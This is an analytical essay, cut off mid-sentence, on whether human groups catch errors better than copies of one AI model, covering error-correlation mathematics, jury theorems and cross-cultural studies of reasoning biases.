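# The error-correcting diversity of human groups, compared with copies of one AI system

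## The claim that people catch errors which copies would share

A copy collective is a group of AI instances that run the same trained model on different tasks or in different contexts. Companies already run such groups with thousands of members. A common worry is that all the members have the same blind spots, so none can catch what another has missed. People who hold this view usually contrast copies with human institutions such as courts, laboratories and markets, whose members supposedly think differently and so correct one another. Philosophers have long drawn this contrast, though it is recent in writing about AI. It combines several claims about people and machines, any of which could be false.

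### Language models and their copies

A language model is an AI system that engineers train to predict what comes next in text, and then train further to follow instructions. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. An algorithm adjusts these weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. Before anyone gives the model a document or a tool, its systematic successes and errors depend on the weights.

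Training a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a file, and running another copy needs only more computer chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the machines used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, which could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as human colleagues would. In September 2026, a smaller group of 10,000 AI agents (models that act with little human supervision) solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that all of them ran on one unreleased OpenAI model. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and communicate within their group, and the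 work took about 2.7 million messages, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, which takes its figures from OpenAI.

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, and sampling is the simplest reason. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same model may therefore give different answers when asked the same question twice.

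Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 70% probability of being the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 30%. Of a hundred copies, about seventy will answer Sydney. A majority vote removes noise, the unsystematic variation between judgments of the same case, but it leaves shared bias, an error that most members of the group make in the same direction. In this example, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 30% for one copy to almost zero for a hundred.

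*Monoculture collapse*, a page on a personal wiki, sums this up as "non-determinism is not independence". That is nearly right. On any one question, the hundred draws are independent of one another, like rolls of a loaded die. But all the copies have the same bias on that question, and they will share whatever bias they have on the next. People can share a bias too. If seven people in ten believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the majority answer in a poll will probably be wrong.

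Copies can also differ in their instructions. A developer can tell one copy to write a program and another to look for faults in it. Two copies that have read different files have different facts to work from. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observe that small changes in the wording of a query can produce wildly different responses, and add that people answering opinion polls behave this way as well. Tools can also give a copy new information. When a copy runs a program and the program crashes, the copy learns something it could not have learned by consulting other copies.

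Developers can also train some instances further for particular jobs, as Amodei suggests. Those instances then have different weights, so the group is no longer strictly a copy collective.

### Where the belief in differing minds comes from

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wondered why human opinion is no worse than it is, since he thought ninety-nine people in a hundred were incapable of judging any given matter that is not self-evident. He answered that human errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through discussion and experience, above all by listening to "persons of every variety of opinion". He thought experience alone was not enough, because someone has to interpret the facts.

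Philosopher of science Karl Popper held that objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" and cannot come from one scientist's efforts to be objective. In a passage from *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, reproduced in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016), he writes that a scientist may be certain that a theory is unassailable, but competitors take this as a challenge. Scientists then settle the dispute through observations and experiments that anybody can repeat.

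Mill and Popper both relied on criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) points out that Mill thought it improved beliefs, while Popper thought it eliminated false theories. Mill wanted critics with other opinions. Popper's critics are rivals, and nothing in the passage requires them to have unusual minds.

Two books did much to shape the modern, popular form of the belief. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) claims that a crowd can judge well if its members are diverse, independent of one another and suitably decentralised. In that account, diversity matters mainly because it adds information, since a crowd of nearly identical people knows little more than any one of them. Scott Page's *The Difference* (2007) makes the bolder claim that a group of people who think differently can solve hard problems better than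 a group of the best individual solvers.

Page (2007) explains what thinking differently means in *Making the Difference*, an article adapted from the book. A *perspective* is a way of representing the possible solutions to a problem, and it determines which solutions look close together. For example, a cook who reaches for the cumin to fix a bland soup may notice the curry powder beside it and try that. If the jars were arranged by colour, the cook might try cinnamon instead. A *heuristic* is a method of searching, such as trying whatever is next to the last thing tried. The best solvers tend to have similar perspectives and heuristics, so they "all get stuck in the same places". Page's argument requires that, for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool of people can see an improvement.

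Cognitive diversity means differences in how people or systems represent problems and reason about them, rather than in the facts they have. Page distinguishes it from diversity of race, gender or age, but expects the two to often go together because people's lives shape how they think.

Page was writing about people, but the argument extends easily to AI. A hundred copies of a brilliant solver, given the same request and materials, would seem to be the extreme case of a team whose members all get stuck at the same point.

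### Who applies it to AI

*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, makes this case, starting with the good practice of sending three engineers to check a bridge or putting two pilots in a cockpit. When independent reviewers agree, their agreement is evidence that they are right. But when several AI agents run on the same underlying model, agreement "may simply mean they're all wrong in the same way". The person supervising them sees confident answers and no objections, just as they would if the answers were correct. The institute advises treating unanimity on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign and adding different kinds of checks, including human review.

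Gradient Institute calls the problem "monoculture collapse", a term from its 2025 report on the risks of multi-agent systems. It applies the term to agents on similar models as well as exact copies, and the explainer extends the warning to models from different companies if their training was alike. The institute's newsletter *Your First Gradient Brief* (May 2026) repeats the point that adding more agents does not catch a flaw that every agent has.

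Amodei draws a similar contrast when answering the objection that many AI systems might keep one another in check, as people do. He replies that "humans vary enormously", whereas AI companies share training techniques that "may fail in a correlated way". He is discussing the danger that systems from different companies acquire harmful aims, which is related to the problem of exact copies making ordinary mistakes but not the same. He also concedes that the balance of power among people sometimes fails.

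Gradient Institute and Amodei both say little about the human side of the comparison. The three engineers at the bridge may well have learned from the same textbook, in which case they could make the same mistakes.

### The argument in steps

Put as a series of premises, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Groups correct errors because their members err differently.
2. Members of human groups do err differently.
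3. Copies of one AI system do not.
4. So human institutions have an advantage over copy collectives in correcting errors.

Premise 1 is about how errors get corrected, and it would be false if something other than differences between people corrected them. Schneier and Sanders list safeguards people have invented against their own mistakes: casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward, firms keep double-entry books, and appellate courts review verdicts. Several of these safeguards can work even when everyone involved thinks the same way. A nurse who reasons exactly as the surgeon does can still find a missing instrument by counting.

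Mill unintentionally gives another example. Before the Catholic Church makes anyone a saint, he notes, it hears a "devil's advocate" against the candidate. The advocate objects because that is the job, whatever he privately believes. Litigation, short selling (betting that a share price will fall) and the race to publish first in science go further and reward one party for finding another's mistakes. If such adversarial incentives explain most of the error-catching in human groups, a copy told to attack another copy's answer might do nearly as well as a person with a different mind. But a motive to find mistakes is of little use to a critic who cannot see them. A prosecutor who shares the judge's misunderstanding of DNA evidence will not correct it, however much she wants to win. So difference and incentive may each be of little use without the other, in which case premise 1 is half true.

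Premise 2 would be false if people mostly erred in the same direction, and some of Mill's observations support that doubt. He says that a man who distrusts his own judgment relies on "the world", meaning the part of it he meets, such as his party, sect, church or class. Mill adds that the same causes that made this man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking, and that whole ages have held opinions that later ages found absurd. On this account, people differ much more between places and centuries than within them, and most institutions recruit from one country, a few professions and two or three living generations. A committee whose members all trained in the same department therefore gets no help in catching its errors from the variety of people elsewhere.

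Premise 3, that copies do not err differently, is false if taken literally, because sampling alone makes their errors differ. A more defensible version is that their errors do not differ enough, and how far that holds depends on the type of error. *Monoculture collapse* compares copies to backup safety equipment that a nuclear plant buys from a single manufacturer. A design defect in one unit is present in every unit, so they fail together. But an identical spare still protects well against a part wearing out. Similarly, a second copy helps with a mistake that came from an unlucky draw, but not with one that the weights make likely every time, unless its instructions, context or tools lead it to a different answer.

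Tools may matter most here, because they can check a group's work independently of its members' judgment. After the OpenAI agents found their Navier–Stokes solution, noze reports, it took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it. A proof checker rejects a bad step no matter how many reviewers approved it. This is close to what Popper wanted from repeatable experiments, and it doesn't require cognitive diversity. Many questions have no such checker, and on those the copies differ only in their instructions and context.

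Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion covers only how well errors are corrected, not how many are made in the first place. An institution that makes ten mistakes and catches five still has more uncaught mistakes than a collective of copies that makes two and catches none.

The premises also read as yes-or-no claims, but error correlation is a matter of degree. It measures how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Human colleagues and copies both fall between these extremes. The question is whether the gap between them is large enough to change how many mistakes a group catches, and whether it is similar across different kinds of work. There is no reason to expect a single answer. Error correlation may differ considerably between a jury, a physics journal and a bond market, and also between a hundred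 copies that have all read the same memo and a hundred that have each run their own experiment.

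## How correlated errors limit what a group can correct

The simplest way for a group to correct its members' errors is to average their estimates. A short calculation shows how much averaging helps for a group of any size and any correlation between members' errors. It also shows how much people would have to differ from one another to have a large advantage over copies of one AI system.

### Averaging judges who err together

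Suppose k judges each estimate a series of quantities, such as next year's inflation in fifty countries. No judge is systematically too high or too low, and all are equally accurate, with each judge's squared error averaging σ² over many items. The errors of any two judges have correlation r, so the product of their errors averages rσ².

The error of the group's average is the sum of the k individual errors, divided by k. Squaring the sum gives k squares, each worth σ² on average, and k(k − 1) products of two different judges' errors, each worth rσ². Dividing by k², and then by σ², leaves the group's squared error as a fraction of one judge's:

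(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

This equals r + (1 − r)/k. Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/k toward zero but doesn't change r, so the group's squared error can't fall below r times a single judge's. If r is 0.5, five judges reduce the squared error to 60% of a single judge's and twenty reduce it to 52.5%, but no number of judges can reduce it below 50%.

Since n independent judges have 1/n of one judge's squared error, it is easy to work out how many of them would match the actual group. The answer is the effective number of judges:

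k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

However large the group, this never exceeds 1/r. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who compared the uncertainty left after consulting correlated experts with the uncertainty left after consulting independent ones. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, note that it is essentially equivalent to a result that Hogarth had published in 1978. For forty judges it gives these values:

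| Error correlation | Squared error of the average, relative to one judge | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 22.0% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Most of the loss in effective judges happens at low correlations. If forty experts have an error correlation of 0.8, replacing them with forty identical judges of the same quality loses about a quarter of one effective judge. If their correlation is 0.2, the same replacement loses three and a half, and squared error rises to four and a half times what it was. The advantage of people over copies therefore depends heavily on how correlated the errors in human groups are. AI panels are not necessarily at the bottom of the table either. The formula gives 2.18 effective votes for nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and 3.51 for ten in *Agreement Overstates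 Evidence* (2026), though both panels consisted of different models, not copies of one.

Real judges differ in accuracy, and some pairs are more alike than others. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2026), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula still holds if r is the average covariance between judges divided by their average variance. In a group with factions, for example, twenty economists from one school, with an error correlation of 0.6, are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. Adding twenty more from the same school raises the total to only 1.64, while adding twenty from an unrelated school instead raises it to 3.2. A copy collective would gain in the same way from a few judges whose errors were unrelated to its own, if it gave them enough weight in the average.

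Negatively correlated judgments are even better than independent ones. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that a crowd does best when its members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one person tends to be too high when another is too low. Two judges with exactly opposite errors would average to the truth every time. In large groups, however, the average correlation can be only slightly negative. Among forty judges it cannot fall below −1/39, or about −0.03, because at that point the errors already cancel completely.

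### Why more variance does not mean less error

The best-known mathematical argument for diversity is the diversity prediction theorem, which Page writes as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Crowd error is the squared error of the average estimate, average error is the mean of the individual squared errors, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. The theorem is true of any set of numbers. If the right answer is 100 and two people guess 90 and 130, their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Their mean guess is 110, so the crowd error is 100, which equals the average error of 500 minus the variance of 400.

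Raising the variance can either raise or lower the crowd's error. Suppose the person who said 130 says 150 instead. The variance rises to 900, the average individual error rises to 1,300, and the crowd error quadruples to 400. If that person stays at 130 and the other says 70 instead, the variance is again 900, but the crowd is exactly right. Nobre and Fontanari (2020) point out in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* that a change in the guesses that raises the variance may also change the average individual error, so its effect on the crowd's error is unpredictable.

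Nobre and Fontanari also tested whether variance helps in practice. They asked 105 students to guess the number of sweets in a jar, then drew 10,000 random subgroups of each of several sizes. The spread of a subgroup's guesses was almost uncorrelated with its error (correlations ranged from −0.005 to 0.07). *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found that wider disagreement went with larger crowd errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects predictions about the American economy. I would not read this as evidence that disagreement does harm, because a quarter that is hard to predict tends to produce both disagreement and large errors.

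Variety helps a group when the benefit of less correlated errors outweighs the loss in individual accuracy. Suppose a judge with a squared error of 1 can average estimates with one of two colleagues. The first is equally accurate, but their errors correlate at 0.8, so averaging reduces the squared error to 0.9. The second is less accurate, with a squared error of 1.5, but errs independently, so averaging reduces it to about 0.63. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, found the same trade-off in a computer simulation. Crowds were most accurate when people were paid more for being right when others were wrong and were prevented from copying one another, but these conditions also produced the least accurate individuals. The trade-off has limits because crowd error cannot be negative. The variance of the judgments therefore can never exceed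 the average individual error, and a group of perfect judges needs no variance. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of the mathematics behind Page's work, also stresses the "indispensable role" of ability.

The theorem also depends on squaring the errors. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical professor who tells the class that everyone missed in the same direction and that each student will lose marks equal to the square root of their error. Two students whose answers are too high by 1 and 9 lose 1 and 3 marks, an average of 2. If both hand in the average of their answers, they are too high by 5 and each lose about 2.2. According to the post, the students would still be wise to discuss the problem, so the value of discussion must come from something other than averaging.

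### Majority votes

Many groups vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

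A secret ballot does not make votes independent. The encyclopedia lists several common causes that can push voters the same way even if they never speak to each other, such as hearing the same witness, learning the same concepts and methods, or sitting in the same hot room.

Condorcet's result can fail even when votes are only slightly correlated. In a standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, any two votes have a correlation of π². If everyone is right 60% of the time and copies the leader 20% of the time, the correlation is only 0.04. When the leader is right, about 68% of the votes are correct. When the leader is wrong, only the 80% who vote independently can be right, and 60% of them are, so about 48% of all votes are correct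 and a large electorate gets the answer wrong. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001, it is right 60% of the time, no better than a single voter.

For averaging, a correlation of 0.04 would have allowed up to 25 effective judges. Majority votes are more fragile because a small shift in opinion can move the group across the 50% line. The effective number of judges is therefore a poor guide to how well a majority vote will do, and so is any single correlation. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews work by Kaniovski showing that groups with the same individual competence and the same pairwise correlation can have very different majority accuracies. It also describes a more hopeful result by Pivato that large electorates can stay reliable if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows,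 for example because people mostly influence their neighbours. Adding copies of an AI system with the same instructions and context does not meet this condition, because the covariance between copies does not shrink as their number grows.

Copies of one AI model can make correlated errors even if their answers to each question are sampled independently. For example, a hypothetical model might answer correctly with probability 0.9 on 80% of yes-or-no questions and with probability 0.1 on the other 20%. Across the whole set, the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.53 because they all do badly on the same questions. One copy is right 74% of the time. A majority vote among very many copies is right only 80% of the time, because it is always wrong on the questions that each copy usually gets wrong.

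Human crowds also face questions on which most people are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's theorem with one under which "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". A later version in the encyclopedia requires only that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The imaginary model meets this condition, so adding copies raises the average accuracy of their majority vote, up to the ceiling of 80%.

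### Shared bias, noise and common shock

Two groups can have the same error correlation for different reasons, and adding judges will not always help them equally. In Page's slides, the expected squared error of an average of n guesses equals the squared bias, plus the variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the covariance. Noise contributes to the variance, so its effect shrinks as n grows, while the effect of shared bias does not.

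Nobre and Fontanari asked 139 students to estimate the length of a 22.4 cm paper strip, and their average guess was 22.0 cm. The same students guessed the number of pages in a 784-page book, and their average was 561, which is 28% too low. Asking more students of the same kind would only have made an average near 561 more certain. For a jar of 636 sweets, the average guess was 531, and large groups were less likely than small ones to come close to the truth, because a large group's average reliably reproduced the bias while a small group's could land near the right answer by luck. Five students picked at random had the best chance, 14%, of averaging within 5% of the truth, and one student picked at random had a better chance than a group of twenty or more.

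Judges can share a bias of this sort even when the correlation between their errors is low, because an ordinary correlation coefficient measures only whether their errors rise and fall together around their own averages. If every judge were 28% too low on every book, apart from some independent noise in percentage terms, the correlation between their percentage errors would be zero. A shared bias shows up in the coefficient only if it is stronger on some items than on others, as with the imaginary model.

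A common shock is an event nobody could have foreseen, which makes all forecasters wrong together. Their errors are highly correlated even though none of them made a mistake in reasoning. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, give the example of a wind that blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. In their model, as the jury grows, its majority settles on the ideal verdict, the one a perfect interpreter of the evidence would reach, which may differ from the correct verdict. If the evidence is misleading in one case out of twenty, even the largest possible jury is wrong that often. The model assumes that each juror interprets the evidence correctly more often than not, which rules out shared bias. Jurors who all misunderstood DNA evidence could settle on a verdict that was neither ideal nor correct.

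Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their guesses are independent, because the errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose events are as likely to happen as not, and are scored 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. The outcome then has a variance of 0.25. Two forecasters give probabilities that average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.05, and their guesses are independent of each other and of the outcome. Each forecaster's error is the guess minus the outcome, so its variance is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30. The two errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83.

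By the formula, forty such forecasters are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, yet averaging their guesses removes almost all of the avoidable error. One forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.30, of which 0.25 is unavoidable because nobody can predict a coin toss. The average of forty has an expected squared error of 0.25125. The avoidable part therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.00125, which is one fortieth, the same reduction as for forty fully independent judges.

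Diebold and colleagues found that the errors of economists forecasting American growth correlate at about 0.8. This correlation could reflect a lot of shared bias or very little. Their model splits each error into an individual component and a component common to all forecasters, but the common component could come from a flawed theory that everyone learned or from an event that surprised everyone. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what a good forecaster could have predicted at the time. Exam questions do not raise this problem because they have settled answers, so correlations from forecasts and exams are not directly comparable.

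These kinds of error also have different remedies. Adding people, or sampling one model more times, reduces independent noise, but correcting a shared bias requires a judge or a test without that bias. A group can respond to a common shock only by collecting more evidence or allowing for surprises in its plans.

### When one finder is enough

Much of what institutions do to correct errors doesn't involve averaging. If ten engineers review a design and one finds a flaw, that discovery still counts even though the other nine missed it.

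Suppose ten reviewers each independently catch 30% of the flaws. The probability that all ten miss a given flaw is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97%. If the group counted something as a flaw only when at least six of the ten had spotted it, the same reviewers would catch about 5%.

Now suppose that half the flaws are invisible to all ten reviewers, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, so a manager who tested them one at a time would see no difference. Together they catch about 50%, and a thousand more reviewers of the same kind would add nothing.

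In this example, the correlation between which flaws two reviewers catch is 0.43. But correlation alone does not determine how many flaws the group catches either. That also depends on whether the flaws reviewers tend to miss are hard to see or impossible to see. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 75% chance of catching any of the easiest 31% of flaws and a 10% chance of catching any of the others. The individual rate is still 30% and the correlation is still 0.43, but ten reviewers now catch about 76% of flaws, and a hundred catch nearly all of them.

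A correlation of 0.8 between reviewers' errors is little different from a correlation of 1 when a group averages estimates, but the difference can be very large when it looks for flaws. If each reviewer has a 92% chance of catching any of the easiest 30% of flaws and a 3% chance of catching any of the others, the correlation is about 0.8, and a hundred reviewers still find about 97% of the flaws. At a correlation of 1 they find 30%, the same as one reviewer. Copies of one model may get some of this benefit through sampling, since a hundred copies will probably find a flaw that each notices 3% of the time, but they won't find a flaw that the model never notices.

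One reviewer who finds a flaw is enough only if the rest of the group can recognise that the flaw is real. Reviewers also raise false alarms. If each of the ten reviewers independently objects to 5% of sound designs, about 40% of sound designs will draw at least one objection. Sometimes a quick test can settle whether an objection is right, as when a program crashes or a proof checker rejects a step. Without such a test, the group has to judge the objection by discussion or a vote, and reviewers who missed the flaw because of a shared bias may reject the one correct report.

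## Which reasoning biases are shared across cultures

A group cannot average away a bias that all its members share, but recruiting from different societies might help it avoid having one. A committee with members from both Mill's London and his Peking might have fewer mistakes in common, depending on how the two cities' biases differ.

### Differences in direction and in strength

Biases that differ only in strength cannot cancel, because the average of several numbers below the truth is also below the truth. If planners in one country underestimate building costs by 20% on average, and planners in another overestimate them by 20%, a committee with equal numbers from each will be right on average. But if both underestimate, one by 10% and the other by 30%, the committee's average will be 20% too low. This is better than the second country's planners would do alone, but worse than the first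 country's would.

When a bias is shared but differs in strength, mixing societies can correct a majority vote. If a trick question fools 60% of people in one society and 30% in another, it fools 45% of an equal mixture, and the majority answers correctly. The second society would have reached the right answer without the first, though. When a group is looking for flaws rather than voting, one member without the bias may be enough, provided that the others accept the correction. A difference in strength is therefore most useful if some people don't have the bias at all.

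Psychologists have documented dozens of biases, including framing, loss aversion, anchoring and overconfidence. *Framing* is the effect of wording on choice. Patients are more willing to have an operation if they are told that 90% of people survive it than if they are told that 10% die. *Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, so that someone turns down a coin toss that would win them £150 or lose them £100. *Anchoring* is the influence of a number someone has just seen on their own estimate. People who are first asked whether the Danube is longer than 500 km guess a shorter length than people who are first asked about 5,000 km. *Overconfidence* is being more certain than one's record justifies, as when a manager gives cost ranges that she is 90% sure of, and four in ten of the real costs fall outside them.

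The direction of an anchoring error depends on the number a person has seen, not on who the person is. People from different continents who have read the same draft budget will err in the same direction, while two neighbours who have seen different numbers can err in opposite directions. Averaging can also reduce overconfidence, even in a group whose members are all overconfident. If one forecaster is 95% sure that a bill will pass and another is 95% sure that it won't, their average is 50%. If both are 95% sure that it will pass, averaging changes nothing. In both cases the group needs members who have seen different things or reached different conclusions, and those members can come from the same society.

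### Choices about risk

The best cross-cultural evidence on framing and loss aversion comes from experiments with gambles. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published *prospect theory*, an account of how people depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. In one of their examples, most people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four, to 25% and 20%, leads many of the same people to prefer the chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by the same number should never change anyone's preference.

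In 2020 an international team asked 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages 17 of the original questions, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, 94% of the questions gave the original result. The team also checked 13 pairs of questions that reveal a bias when people answer them inconsistently, and 12 of the pairs replicated. The exception was a pair testing whether people avoid risk when winning and seek it when losing. People split almost evenly on both questions, so they showed no clear preference that could reverse between gains and losses.

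Of the effects, 77% were weaker than in 1979, and their sizes varied between countries by more than chance would explain. But in most countries at least 90% of the contrasts replicated, and in every country at least 77% did. Whether a contrast replicated depended much more on the question than on the country. The countries therefore differed mostly in the strength of the effects, not their direction. A panel with one member from each of the 19 countries would probably show the same biases as a panel from any one of them.

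Only 47% of the paired choices fitted prospect theory and not expected utility theory, so people within each country still disagreed a lot. The sample was also narrow for a study of 19 countries. Fourteen of them were European, none was African, and two thirds of the participants had been to university.

For *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) gave 2,939 students in 30 countries, including Ethiopia, Nigeria, Cambodia and Nicaragua, a series of choices between a gamble and a sure amount. The sure amount rose in steps, and the point at which a student switched from the gamble to the sure amount showed how much the gamble was worth to that student. The students played one of their choices for real money, with stakes adjusted to local prices.

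In every country the students responded too little to changes in probability, so they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued nearly certain ones. The worldwide estimates imply that they treated a 12.5% chance of €20 as a 24% chance, and an 87.5% chance as a 76% chance. This looks more like a mistake than a preference, since students with better grades did it less. Loss aversion also appeared in every country. On average, students weighed a loss about 1.9 times as much as an equal gain, and the estimates put 94% of individuals between 1 (no loss aversion) and 5. A mixed group would therefore contain hardly anyone who weighed gains more than losses.

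At even odds, the bias ran in different directions in different countries. American students valued a 50% chance of €20 at less than €10, its average payout, while students in Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam valued it at more. If a group with members from all these countries had to price such a gamble, their errors would partly cancel. Disliking risk is arguably a preference rather than an error, but an investment committee that always undervalues risky projects still loses money.

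Of the traits measured, students' general optimism or pessimism varied least by country, and this is the trait on which biases could cancel out in a mixed committee. Country explained 13% of the variation in optimism or pessimism about winning, and 6% in the equivalent measure for losses. It explained around 30% for sensitivity to probability and for loss aversion, but countries differ only in the strength of these biases, so they would not cancel out. Most of the variation in all these measures was between individuals in the same country.

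Standard survey measures of national culture, such as individualism, explained almost none of the differences between countries, while income per head and a few other economic indicators explained between 43% and 70%. Students from poorer countries were more willing to take risks. A committee of Germans, Americans, Australians and Japanese would come from four continents but be similarly cautious about gambles. L'Haridon and Vieider considered whether students might be unrepresentative of their countries, but villagers in rural Ethiopia had much the same attitudes to risk as Ethiopian students.

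Biases about money could be unusually uniform across cultures. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by the psychologist Richard Klein, covered a wider range of topics by repeating 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the original findings replicated. Those that failed tended to fail everywhere, and the strongest effects varied most clearly in size between samples. Results differed little between Western, rich, industrialised societies and others. If a finding fails to replicate in one place, that is therefore weak evidence that people there think differently, because it may well also fail in the place where psychologists first reported it.

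### Learning from experience

In all the gambling experiments so far, the participants read the odds. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anllo, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) had people learn the odds by trial and error as well as read them. Its 561 participants came from countries including Japan, Morocco, India, Iran and Argentina.

Participants first chose repeatedly between two symbols and saw how many points each would have given. In one pair, the better symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the worse one did so 25% of the time. Another pair had the same odds, but its symbols gave 1 point instead of 10. People in every country learned to pick the better symbol in each pair.

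The researchers then rearranged the pairs. In one new pair, participants chose between the worse symbol from the rich pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the poor pair, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 33% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They seemed to have learned how each symbol compared with the other in its original pair rather than how many points it was worth. Choices were worse than chance in all 11 countries, with no significant differences between countries. A vote would have selected the less valuable symbol in each country, and also across all 11 combined.

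When the same participants saw the odds and prizes in writing, about 60% chose correctly. Here the countries did differ, but only in how much people undervalued the prizes. In the study's model, a 10-point prize felt like 2.8 points to the median Chilean and 6.2 points to the median Israeli. Recruiting from 11 countries had not corrected the original error, but showing people the odds corrected much of it.

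Anllo and colleagues suggest that judging rewards by comparison comes from a basic constraint on how brains encode value, and similar experiments with other species have given similar results. Their sample is too narrow to settle the question, since nearly all the participants were university-educated and their average age was 24. But they differed widely in religiosity, social status and individualism, with no visible effect on the mistake.

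People can also make opposite errors because they learned about a risk in different ways. According to *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination. A parent who reads about a rare side effect may overestimate the danger, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children without trouble may underestimate it. The two may well share a culture, but their errors differ in direction, so a joint estimate could be better than either.

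### The case for deeper differences

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made the best-known case against assuming that minds are alike. They argued that psychologists had mistaken the habits of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies for human nature. About 96% of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population, and many were university students.

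One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Americans usually offer close to half and often reject offers much lower than that. In some small-scale societies, people offer about a quarter and the other player accepts it, while in others people turn down offers of more than half. These responses differ in direction, since some groups reject only low offers and others also reject generous ones. But the differences are in norms, and the game has no correct offer. Having members with different norms would help a group avoid errors mainly when it has to predict how people will behave. For example, American aid officials might all assume that nobody refuses a generous gift, and a colleague from a place where gifts create heavy obligations could tell them otherwise. The colleague would be contributing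 a fact about that place, which a well-read American could also supply.

Another example is closer to what Page calls a perspective, a way of representing a problem. English speakers usually describe where things are using left and right, whereas speakers of some other languages use compass directions even for objects on a table. If a researcher shows people a row of objects, then asks them to turn around and rebuild it, English speakers tend to preserve the left-right order, while speakers of these other languages tend to preserve the east-west order. Both answers are valid, but the two groups would find different navigation problems easy, so a search party might gain from including people from both.

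### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

The paper's most famous example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line whose ends have fins spreading outward looks longer than an equal line with ordinary arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, saw a strong illusion, while the San, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa, seemed hardly to see it. Segall's team proposed that growing up among carpentered buildings trains people to see the fins as the corners of rooms and houses. Henrich and his co-authors concluded that the illusion was a "culturally evolved by-product". They asked which mental processes psychologists can safely assume to be universal if even the apparent length of a line depends on upbringing.

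Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. They collect evidence that the illusion arises without carpentry, and sometimes without sight:

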